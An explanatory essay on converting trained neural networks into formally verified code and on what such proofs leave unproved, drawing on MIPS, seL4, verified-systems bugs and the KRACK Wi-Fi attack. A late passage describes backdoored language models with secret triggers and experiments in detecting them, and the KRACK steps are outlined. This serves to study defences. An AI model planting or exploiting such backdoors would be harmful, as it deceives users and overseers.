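# Writing formal safety specifications for AI models converted into verified code

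## What does it mean to turn a trained model into verified code?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score. The trained network often works very well, but reading its weights reveals almost nothing about how it works. Engineers therefore judge networks mostly by testing them, and a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

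Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a piece of ordinary code behaves in a stated way on every possible input. Some AI safety researchers want similar proofs for AI. They propose working out which algorithm a trained network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code (distilled code), and proving that code safe before anyone relies on it. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents the most ambitious version of this proposal. Critics reply that a proof of safety needs an exact definition of "safe", and usually a mathematical description of the world in which the code acts, and that writing these becomes the hard part of the problem.

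### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A formal specification states in a mathematical language what a system must or must not do, precisely enough for a machine to check a proof against it. For example, the specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers has two clauses: each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it, and every number appears as many times in the output as in the input. The second clause is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returns an empty list would count as correct.

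Formal verification means proving that a program or system satisfies a formal specification for every case the specification covers. For a program P, the thing to prove often has this shape:

for every input x, if pre(x) holds, then post(x, P(x)) holds.

Here "pre" is the precondition, which describes the inputs the program has to handle, and "post" is the postcondition, which describes an acceptable output for each input. A property of this form is an input–output property, because it involves only the program's inputs and outputs.

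People do this work with proof assistants and verification languages. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and the software checks that each step follows. Lean users had built up more than 100,000 machine-checked theorems by 2023, by Tegmark and Omohundro's count. In a verification language such as Dafny, which is closer to everyday programming, the programmer writes code with preconditions and postconditions next to it, and an automatic prover tries to show that the code meets them. The prover gets stuck in complicated places, and the programmer then has to supply hints.

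A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program checks the proof by testing each step in order. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Metamath, a formal system for mathematics whose checker takes only about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

Finding the proof is much harder. An alphabet of k symbols allows kⁿ strings of length n, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and nearly all of them are worthless. Good mathematicians and good software reduce the search by breaking a theorem into smaller ones, though they still have to guess where to split it. With two symbols, if a proof of length 2n splits into two halves that can be searched for separately, the search covers 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ strings instead of 2²ⁿ. For n = 50, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings instead of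 10³⁰.

The safety argument relies heavily on proofs being easier to check than to find. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. An untrusted AI model could write a program and a proof, both far too long for any human to follow, and people could still rely on the result if a short checker they understand accepted the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. People also need to be able to trust the specification, since a checker will accept the empty-list program if the second clause of the sorting specification is missing.

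### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to learn, then deploying code instead. Networks are good at learning because their output changes smoothly as their weights change, so a training procedure can repeatedly calculate and make small adjustments that reduce the error. Python programs can't be improved this way, because changing one character usually breaks a program, and a search has to jump between separate points in an enormous space of possible programs. But this smoothness helps only during training. Once training has ended, Tegmark and Omohundro argue, the network is just one of many ways to run the computation, and an inconvenient one for proving things, since the insides of a language model look far too messy for easy formal verification. They expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, though they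 call this expectation controversial.

Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind proof-carrying code, which is software supplied with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. George Necula introduced the idea in his 1998 thesis for modest properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never treats one kind of data as another). The recipient checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to whole AI systems and enforce it with chips that run only code that comes with a valid proof.

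They divide the making of such code into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and the knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification that the code must satisfy.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
4. Generate a proof that the code meets it.

In traditional software, people do all four steps. Machine learning already does the first better than people for many tasks, such as translation and image generation, but the algorithm it discovers is hidden in the model's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep doing the second step, with AI helping them check that they haven't left out any desirable property. They call steps 3 and 4 the "two really hard steps". As evidence, they cite what they describe as the gargantuan effort people put into producing both the code and the proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system. Safe infrastructure for advanced AI would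 need such code and proofs quickly and in large amounts, so they want AI to produce them.

This ranking of the steps is one of the main points that critics of Tegmark and Omohundro dispute. The two acknowledge that some specifications are hard, and give "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example of a complex requirement. They set it aside in favour of narrower goals, such as proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials.

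They see two routes for the third step. In the first, a language model writes the code directly, but they worry that a model able to put all of its own buried knowledge into code might need roughly human-level general intelligence, and by then the method could come too late. In the second, another AI system with full access to the first one's weights writes the code. This is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal workings to find the algorithms it carries out. Tegmark later tried this second route on a small scale.

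### Binary addition, from network to proof

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. MIPS trains a small network on a task, such as adding two binary numbers, and then extracts a Python program from it with no human help.

MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a running memory, the hidden state h:

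hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

At step i, a small neural network f combines the old memory with the new input xᵢ to get a new memory, and another small network, g, computes the output yᵢ from that new memory. For addition, each input is a pair of binary digits, one from each number, starting with the lowest digit. Each output should be the matching digit of the sum.

MIPS first trains networks to find the smallest one that can do the task. It starts with tiny designs and tries larger ones, training each from five random starting points, until one network gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 samples. It then tries smaller designs again to see whether one of them also works. For binary addition, it chose a network whose hidden state is just two numbers.

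Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, because one can stretch or rotate the hidden state and undo the change in the next layer. Training produces an arbitrary one of these sets, so MIPS next converts it to a simpler equivalent set and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. In another task, summing the last five numbers in a list, this step turns an extracted program full of constants such as 483 and −187 into one that stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them up.

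The third stage turns the network into a table. Michaud and colleagues recorded the hidden state at every step of every training example and plotted the roughly 10,000 points, which fell into four tight clusters. MIPS treats these clusters as the four possible values of two bits. It tries all 24 ways of assigning two-bit labels to the clusters and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the output digit and the other the carry. With two bits of memory and two bits of input, the network's whole behaviour fits in a table of sixteen rows.

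Last, MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table (the technique is called symbolic regression) and drops them into a ready-made loop. For binary addition it produced this program, to which the comments are a later addition:

```python
def f(s, t):
    a = 0; b = 0               # a: output digit, b: carry
    ys = []
    for i in range(10):
        c = s[i]; d = t[i]     # next digit of each number
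        next_a = b ^ c ^ d     # 1 if an odd number of these are 1
        next_b = b + c + d > 1 # carry if two or more are 1
        a = next_a; b = next_b
        y = a
        ys.append(y)
    return ys
```

In binary, with the lowest digit first and the remaining zeros left out, 6 is 0110 and 3 is 1100. The first step in adding them is 0 plus 1, which gives 1 with no carry. The second step adds 1 and 1, giving 0 and carrying 1. The third adds 1, 0 and the carry, giving 0 and carrying 1 again. In the fourth, both digits are 0, so the result is the carried 1. The output is 1001, which is 9. This method is called a ripple-carry adder, and it is the addition children learn at school, done in base two, which nobody had supplied to MIPS.

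Up to this point the evidence that the program is right consists of tests. Michaud and colleagues then converted the Python into Dafny, a step they describe as manual, and proved it correct. The specification in their Dafny file requires the output to equal what one gets by turning both lists of digits into ten-bit numbers, adding them with Dafny's own built-in addition, and turning the result back into a list. Writing val(s) for the number that the digits s₀, …, s₉ represent, that is, the sum of sᵢ·2ⁱ, the theorem is:

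for all s and t in {0,1}¹⁰, val(f(s,t)) = (val(s) + val(t)) mod 2¹⁰.

The "mod 2¹⁰" is there because ten digits leave no room for a carry out of the last place.

To verify the loop, Dafny needed a loop invariant, a fact that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. The important invariant here is that, at the start of each step, b is 1 exactly when the digits of the previous step produced a carry. Once Dafny has confirmed that a single pass preserves this, the invariant holds for all ten passes, and so every output digit is correct.

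The theorem covers 2²⁰ pairs of numbers, a little over a million. One test batch could have contained at most a sixteenth of them, though a computer could try them all. With 64-digit numbers there would be 2¹²⁸ pairs, far too many to try, so only a proof could cover them. Michaud and colleagues write that their adder correctly adds any binary numbers, and Tegmark makes the same claim in *Provably Safe AI*. The proof in the printed Dafny file covers only ten-digit numbers, although the argument about the carry looks as if it would extend to any length.

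Addition was one of 62 benchmark tasks, all operations on lists of bits or whole numbers that the recurrent network had already learned to perform with 100% accuracy. MIPS extracted a fully accurate program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when shown examples of inputs and outputs, but missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS could not extract addition in bases 3 through 7, even though the networks had learned it. In some tasks, noise blurred the clusters and made a few entries in the table wrong. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network kept a continuous quantity in its memory, so there was no finite table to extract. A task counted as solved if the program passed its tests. Michaud and colleagues present a Dafny proof only for the adder, and they list automatic verification of the other programs as future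 work.

### Extraction from larger models since 2024

Later work uses transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, instead of recurrent networks. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer designed to be converted into code. During training, its internal choices become all-or-nothing, until each attention unit copies a value from one position to another and each arithmetic unit typically combines just two numbers. Formulas for such small parts are easy to find. The extracted programs match MIPS's perfect scores on most of the tasks the two systems share, and they also handle five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a damped oscillator, that MIPS could not. On binary addition they score 0.99, which would be good enough for most machine learning, but a program that gets even one sum wrong cannot be proved to add correctly.

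*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small, ordinary transformers. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror a transformer's. The paper shows that an exactly equivalent RASP-like program always exists if a rescaling operation inside the network can be replaced with a simpler linear one. That program may be too long to be useful to a reader. For one four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the exact translation had 16,201,616 lines before pruning reduced it to three.

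The pruned programs are no longer guaranteed to be equivalent to the network. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where the network handled inputs longer than those it was trained on, and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) where it did so. They extracted no short program from networks that failed on longer inputs. They doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but they think it may contain simple programs for particular jobs.

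Work on real language models has so far dealt only with parts of them. An attention head is a component that determines, for each word in a text, which other words the model draws information from. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) summarised the patterns of individual heads and had another language model write Python programs to reproduce them. They then replaced the real patterns with the programs in models of up to about three billion parameters, leaving the rest of each model as a neural network. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 16% in the best case. This result may overstate how well the programs work. In TinyLlama, one of the models tested, deleting the first quarter of the heads did about as little damage as replacing them with programs, which suggests that those heads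 contributed little.

Researchers can also train a network to be readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections and a person can trace the ones responsible for a simple task. They report that it remains hard to keep such models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

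*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes the closest thing yet to an AI system that studies another from its weights alone. Kundu used Claude Opus 5.5 to repeat an experiment that Takehi and colleagues had run on GPT-6 Astra. Given the raw weights of small game-playing networks in a prompt, Claude named the right Atari game for three of four networks. It also repaired two failing controllers by editing their weights. But when asked which language each of three small text models had been trained on, it answered "English" every time, although one had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structure it recognises and otherwise falls back on what is generally likely. Claude produced descriptions and new weights, but no distilled code to verify.

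Researchers have therefore shown complete extraction followed by a proof only on toy problems, while work on larger models has produced approximations of parts. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark predicts that the vast majority of a large language model's parameters will turn out to store facts, which could be moved into a database, leaving a much smaller set of algorithms to verify. How far extraction will go is an open question.

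### What the adder had that an assistant lacks

Even if extraction succeeded completely and produced a general-purpose AI assistant as readable code, the second of the four steps would remain. That step took no effort for the adder, because "adds correctly" has an exact definition that everyone accepts, and Dafny has addition built in.

Consider an AI assistant that answers questions about a child's fever or manages a company's email. One can write input–output properties for it, such as that no reply exceeds a thousand words or contains a password from a given list. But most of what people want from it are outcome properties, which concern what happens in the world after the program acts, such as that the child gets better or that the email does not ruin anyone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that verifying an outcome property requires a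 world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The paper's framework, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model with a safety specification, which defines which effects or behaviours are acceptable, and a verifier, the procedure that checks or bounds how far the system meets that specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice as an example of a specification that is difficult to write. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. In the Dafny file for the adder, a single line requires the output to equal the sum of the inputs, and the whole proof is meant to show that it does. For a general assistant, someone would have to decide what to require instead.

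## What does a proof about a program leave unproved?

Even when everyone agrees on what a program should do, a programmer can write the requirement down wrongly, and the proof checker won't detect the mistake. A sorting program that always returns an empty list passes if the programmer forgets to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. With that requirement, exactly one output meets the specification for any list of numbers. Few specifications are this precise, and even this one leaves out things a user would care about. It sets no limit on running time or memory. If the list contains "10" and "9" as text, alphabetical order puts "10" first, which may surprise someone who wanted numerical order. And if the specification only restricts what the program returns, a program that runs forever also meets it, so programmers have to prove separately that the program stops.

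### Four levels

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing programs on random inputs, distinguishes four levels: the properties that should always or never be true, the specification that describes what the system does, the implementation that does it, and physical reality, which is what people ultimately care about. He considers the gap between each level and the next a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method.

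If a hospital uses the sorting program in its emergency room, the desired property is that the most urgent patient comes first. The specification is the two sorting clauses, applied to urgency scores. The implementation is the code, and the reality is a computer running that code on scores that nurses typed in. A formal proof shows that the implementation satisfies the specification. If 1 means "most urgent" in one department and "least urgent" in another, the program can put a less urgent patient first even though the proof is still valid.

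Somebody could write the property as a formula too, and prove that the specification implies it. This catches some mistakes, but the same doubt applies to the new formula. No proof can check whether a formula matches what people want, so at some point a person has to compare the two.

A proof can also rely on an inaccurate model of the code. Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, and Hatfield-Dodds warns that proofs that treat these approximations as exact real numbers can lead to irrelevant conclusions. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ equals 0 because 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶.

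### What seL4's developers assume

The seL4 kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification, and for some types of processor they extended the proof to the machine code that the chip runs. The project also publishes a list of what it takes for granted, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main assumptions are these:

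- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, don't overwrite the kernel.
- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which secrets could leak.

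The developers know that the assumption about leaks is false, because a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long another program takes, and the proof does not cover timing. The theorem that secrets do not leak therefore applies only to the channels in the model. The proof has another weak point in its treatment of virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory. The developers had to work out by hand which conditions make the kernel's own memory behave as the model predicts, and the proof assistant can't check whether they missed one.

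The seL4 researchers have shortened their list of unproved assumptions over time. The original report on the proof, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, was correct. An automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on supported processors. Other research groups have verified assembly code and hardware management, so the list could shrink further.

seL4's developers see the list as an advantage, because someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines. This seems right, as long as people do examine them. But the developers also write that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to check these by other means. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The project's overview of its proofs adds that users may expect things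 of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of the same data on several computers so that a service can survive a crash. Keeping the copies consistent is difficult when messages get lost or arrive twice, so programmers use elaborate protocols to do it. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, although they had searched there specifically.

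Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part of a system to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, so the server crashed when only part of one arrived. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands but did not check for line breaks inside them, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. When saving data, Verdi erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between destroyed both.

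One of the eleven bugs was in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified program. A function that lists the requests a lagging computer has missed ran out of memory when the computer was more than 500,000 requests behind. The list would have been correct, but nobody had proved anything about how much memory the function needed.

Three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file and read its printed output. If the prover crashed, the build program stopped reading at the error count, before the line reporting the crash, and would approve any program, including one that asserted something false. IronFleet also came with mismatched files that made the prover crash. The critical tool bugs were all outside the core that does the logical reasoning, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to rely on a tiny proof checker. But people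 also have to trust whatever runs the checker and reports its result.

The remaining two bugs were in specifications, and IronFleet's resembles the sorting example. A request can arrive twice, because networks sometimes duplicate packets and clients resend requests that seem lost. IronFleet's code recognised duplicates and carried out each request once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They then combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value.

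IronFleet's developers answered that they had known about the omission, and that their definition of "linearizability", the standard they had set out to prove, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Linearizability means roughly that the group of computers behaves like a single one. Fonseca and colleagues understood the word differently. If specialists can disagree about a technical term that has a mathematical definition, they will probably disagree about "harm" too.

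Fonseca and colleagues studied a small sample of research prototypes and warn against generalising from it. The proofs do seem to have helped where they applied. The researchers also found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. A verified component can fail only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching one.

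### How attackers got around a secure handshake

WPA2 is a security standard that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to derive a fresh encryption key. Researchers published proof sketches for the core of the handshake in 2005, and others had proved the encryption method secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still read the traffic.

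WPA2 combines the key with a packet number n to get a string of bits K(n), and adds it to the message p bit by bit to get the encrypted packet:

c = p ⊕ K(n).

Here ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. This is safe only if the laptop never uses the same number twice with the same key. If it does, the K(n) terms cancel:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

An attacker who knows or can guess one of the messages can then calculate the other. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe how to force the repetition:

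1. The attacker relays messages between the laptop and the router. After the third message, the laptop installs the key, sets its packet number to 0 and sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks the confirmation. Meanwhile, the laptop starts sending encrypted data.
3. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and sets its packet number back to 0.

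Cremers and colleagues also give an example of a security property in the notation of Tamarin, the prover they used. In words, it is:

for every user, key and time t, if the user has installed the key at time t, then there is no time at which the attacker knows the key.

This remains true throughout the attack described above, in which the attacker never learns the key and doesn't need it. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) points out that one proof had shown that the handshake keeps the key secret and another that the encryption is secure. Nobody had proved the handshake and the encryption secure in combination. The encryption was safe only if packet numbers did not repeat, and the proof about the handshake did not rule out installing a key twice.

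*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal verification company Galois, argues that the attack did not invalidate either proof, because neither covered the behaviour that the attack exploits. That is fair, but users were still vulnerable. Galois puts some of the blame on researchers who announce that they have "proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something narrower, because readers then stop looking for problems in the part that the proof left out.

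The vulnerability was in the standard, so a laptop that followed it perfectly was open to attack. The first repairs also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed one, the standards body adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 the two researchers bypassed both. Cremers and colleagues later built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. It let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers, and it included a power-saving mode that affects security even though it looks irrelevant. With this model they could prove that certain countermeasures work. The proofs give good reason to trust the repair, but researchers had to learn from the attacks what the model needed to contain.

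### The Perseverance landing

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 using a vision system that steered it away from dangerous ground. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* reports that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to check the navigation system's design. PropCheck explores every state that a design can reach, which the article says ensures that the design is free of bugs for all legal inputs. This is a vendor's claim, since Siemens, which sells PropCheck, published the same text on its blog.

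Critics of provably safe AI use the rover as an example of a proof that doesn't extend beyond the computer. PropCheck did not show that the parachute would open, or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way down. Critics usually say the tool verified the rover's onboard software, but the article describes only a check of one system's design, in chip-design vocabulary. JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021) describes rigorous testing on Earth as the preparation for the landing.

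The critics also rely on two figures. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and, by one analysis, software and programming errors account for about 20% of the risk. Smithsonian Magazine likewise reports that roughly half of the craft sent to the surface of Mars have been destroyed. If both figures are right, perfect software would have reduced the losses from about 50 in every 100 missions to about 40. This estimate is rough because the figures combine decades of very different spacecraft.

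### Smith, Fetzer and their critics

Philosophers and computer scientists argued about these limits in the 1980s. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith recalls that in October 1960 an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack after its radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. The designers had not thought about the moon, so the system raised a false alarm even though nothing had broken.

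Smith argues that every program relies on a model that leaves out most of the world. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification, and people write both in terms of that model. But the program acts on the world itself, including the parts the model omits. The proof establishes that two descriptions are consistent with each other, and Smith thinks "correct" is a misleading word for that.

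James Fetzer, also a philosopher, went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that proof cannot guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, and they can prove what an abstract machine will do because its definition fixes its behaviour. But a running program controls a physical machine, and only experience can show how a physical machine behaves.

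Ten computer scientists called the article ill-informed and dangerous in an angry letter to *Communications of the ACM*, the journal that had published it. They complained that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, which did not claim to offer absolute guarantees about physical machines. John Dobson and Brian Randell were less hostile in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989), which contrasts what people expected of verification with what specialists knew about its limits.

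The ten were right that uncertainty about hardware is no reason to give up on proofs. Engineers can't be certain about steel either, and they still calculate whether a bridge will stand. Fetzer's objection doesn't refute a conditional claim such as "if these assumptions are true, the kernel meets its specification." But it applies directly to Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim that it will be "provably physically impossible" for their systems to break the rules that govern them.

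### Can attackers always break what nobody can prove safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that anything short of proof is dangerous. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is about first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not" and "for all". Let T be a set of axioms and φ a statement. A model of T, in the logician's sense, is any mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. The theorem is:

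if φ is true in every model of T, then there is a proof of φ from T.

So if φ has no proof from T, φ is false in at least one model of T. Tegmark and Omohundro add that computers have only finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful hostile AI might then find that way.

But the model in which φ is false doesn't have to be the real machine. Imagine a counter that can show 0, 1, 2 or 3. It starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step, wrapping around, so it shows 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The safety property is that it never shows 3. If xₜ is the number it shows after t steps, a full description is:

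x₀ = 0, xₜ₊₁ = (xₜ + 2) mod 4.

The proof is easy. The counter starts on an even number, adding 2 keeps it even, and 3 is odd.

Now suppose the engineer knows less about the counter and writes only that it starts at 0 and changes at every step. These axioms can't prove that the counter never shows 3, because the sequence 0, 3, 0, 3 satisfies them too. By the completeness theorem, such a sequence must exist whenever there is no proof. The real counter still never shows 3, and an attacker can't make it show 3 by exploiting what the engineer left out of the axioms.

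The opposite can happen if we keep the full description but a cosmic ray flips the last bit of the counter while it shows 2. In binary, 2 is 10 and 3 is 11, so the counter then shows 3. The proof is still valid, but one of its axioms was momentarily false of the physical counter.

So Tegmark and Omohundro's conclusion depends on a set of axioms. A missing proof implies a real vulnerability only if the machine can do everything the axioms allow and an attacker can make it happen. The axioms also have to be true of the machine for an existing proof to protect it.

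Their remark about finitely many states matters. Suppose a program with unlimited memory checks every possible proof from the standard axioms of mathematics and opens a vault if it ever finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the vault stays shut forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms cannot prove that it will.

This can't happen with a finite machine whose rules are completely known, because one can, in principle, list every state the machine can reach. If the list contains a bad state, the path to it is an attack. Otherwise, the list is a proof. This argument doesn't need the completeness theorem. But the list may be extremely long, since one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. There is often a much shorter proof, like the one about even numbers, but this isn't guaranteed. In practice, engineers will know only that nobody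 has found a proof, which is much weaker than knowing that none exists.

The finite states are also states of an idealised computer. A physical computer has voltages, heat and radio emissions, which attackers can exploit. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is an open problem how to bound the errors that arise from treating a physical device as a computation. Until someone solves it, their argument does not cover locks, motors or DNA synthesisers. Modelling the physics and biology around such devices is a further problem. The argument still supports a more modest lesson, that designers who can't prove a safety property of their own model should find out whether an assumption is missing or the design is flawed.

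### Is this the machine in the proof?

Suppose someone has proved that a DNA synthesiser design cannot make any virus on a list of dangerous ones. How can a buyer know that their machine matches that design?

A program is a string of bits, so a checker can read exactly what the processor will run. This is one reason it was worth extending the seL4 proof to machine code. A physical machine can't be matched to its design as exactly, because it may contain a defective part or a secretly added circuit. To rule these out, the buyer would need the full design and a way to take the machine apart down to its smallest components. Giving inspectors that kind of access would create new security risks.

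Tegmark and Omohundro want secure chips with tamper-detecting sensors to check the proofs. Such a chip can block any code other than the code in the proof, but buyers still have to trust that the chip matches its design. This may be an improvement, since inspecting one type of chip carefully is more realistic than inspecting every machine that contains it.

Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet sees only its replies, so the company could publish a proof about one program and run another without the user being able to tell. A secure chip in the company's data centre could sign a statement of which program it is running, but the user would then have to trust the maker of the chip.

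## Does having code instead of network weights tell us what to prove?

Suppose researchers turn a hospital's trained advice model into readable Python, and everyone trusts the computer that runs it. A prover can now work on the code, but someone has to give it a theorem to prove, and Tegmark and Omohundro leave that job to people. Readable code makes the job easier in some ways because people can see what the program does, but they still have to decide whether that is what they want.

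### Correctness, equivalence and safety

Let N be the original network and D the distilled code. A company that announces it has "verified the code" could mean that D computes a function F that people had already defined:

for every input x, D(x) = F(x).

This is a correctness proof, like the one for the binary adder. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest collecting many such problems to test extraction methods. Each problem would pair a known algorithm, such as Quicksort, with a network trained on its inputs and outputs, and researchers would try to recover the algorithm, or an equivalent one, from the network. This is a sensible test because the researchers already know the correct algorithm. But people mostly train networks for tasks where nobody can write F down, such as finding the right reply to a worried parent.

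The company could instead mean that D behaves like the network:

for every input x, D(x) = N(x).

This equivalence proof doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, because the code only has to match the network's answers. In practice, researchers usually measure equivalence on a sample of inputs. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) converts the neural controllers of simulated creatures into symbolic rules. It defines distillation accuracy as the percentage of inputs on which the rules and the network choose the same action. Huang and colleagues accept an accuracy of 90%.

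In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute gave two language models the weights of a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout. The language models had to rewrite the network as Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested and, like the network, averaged about 503 points per game. The same method worked on three other Breakout networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and it copied the lowest-scoring network as accurately as the highest-scoring one. All four networks were unusually easy to convert because language models had written their weights directly, following an explicit plan, instead of training them.

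The equivalence proof shows only that D(x) = N(x) for every input x, which can be true even if N is harmful. If N gives dangerous advice for some input, D gives the same advice.

What the hospital's patients care about is whether the effects of the advice are acceptable. This requires a safety proof, which needs a world model W:

for every input x, the effects that W predicts for D(x) are acceptable.

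If the code D is proved safe and the network N is proved to always give the same output, then N is safe too, and the hospital can keep running it. If the two agree on only 99% of test inputs, this argument does not cover about 10,000 of every million conversations, even if the test inputs were typical. A hospital that runs D instead of N does not need the equivalence proof for safety, and would want it only to keep whatever made the network useful.

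Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar separation when they discuss translating a program from C into Rust. Their specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one, and also to be free of classes of security vulnerabilities that somebody has to specify.

### What people can learn by reading the code

Reading code can still suggest what to put in a specification. According to Goworek and colleagues, the two language models that converted the best Breakout network both found that two of its units track the ball's direction and four compute which column it will come down in. The next layer then sends the paddle to that column. Neither language model found any connection to the bricks, although breaking bricks is the point of the game. This does little harm in Breakout, since a player who keeps returning the ball breaks bricks anyway. But if a doctor read distilled medical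 code and found that a patient's allergies had no effect on which drug it recommended, the doctor would know to add a requirement about allergies.

Code might also expose a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a secret trigger. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They then gave GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of this model and a clean one, and asked which was poisoned. Astra picked the right one in all ten runs when they had mixed the poison in throughout training, but it never found the keyword or worked out what it did. In readable code, the same backdoor could be a single line checking for the keyword, which any reader would question.

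This is a hope so far, because nobody has distilled a whole language model. The distillation might also lose the trigger. If researchers compare the code with the network only on ordinary messages, code without the backdoor can match the network perfectly. Running that code would be safer than running the network, but anyone who read it to learn about the network would wrongly conclude that the network has no backdoor.

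With readable code, people can also write specifications about a program's internal variables. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and point out that nobody can verify this without a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs. If distilled code had a variable called `risk` that held the estimated chance of harm, a programmer could require that the code never return advice when `risk` is above 0.01. This requirement would be exact and probably easy to prove, but how much it protected anyone would depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

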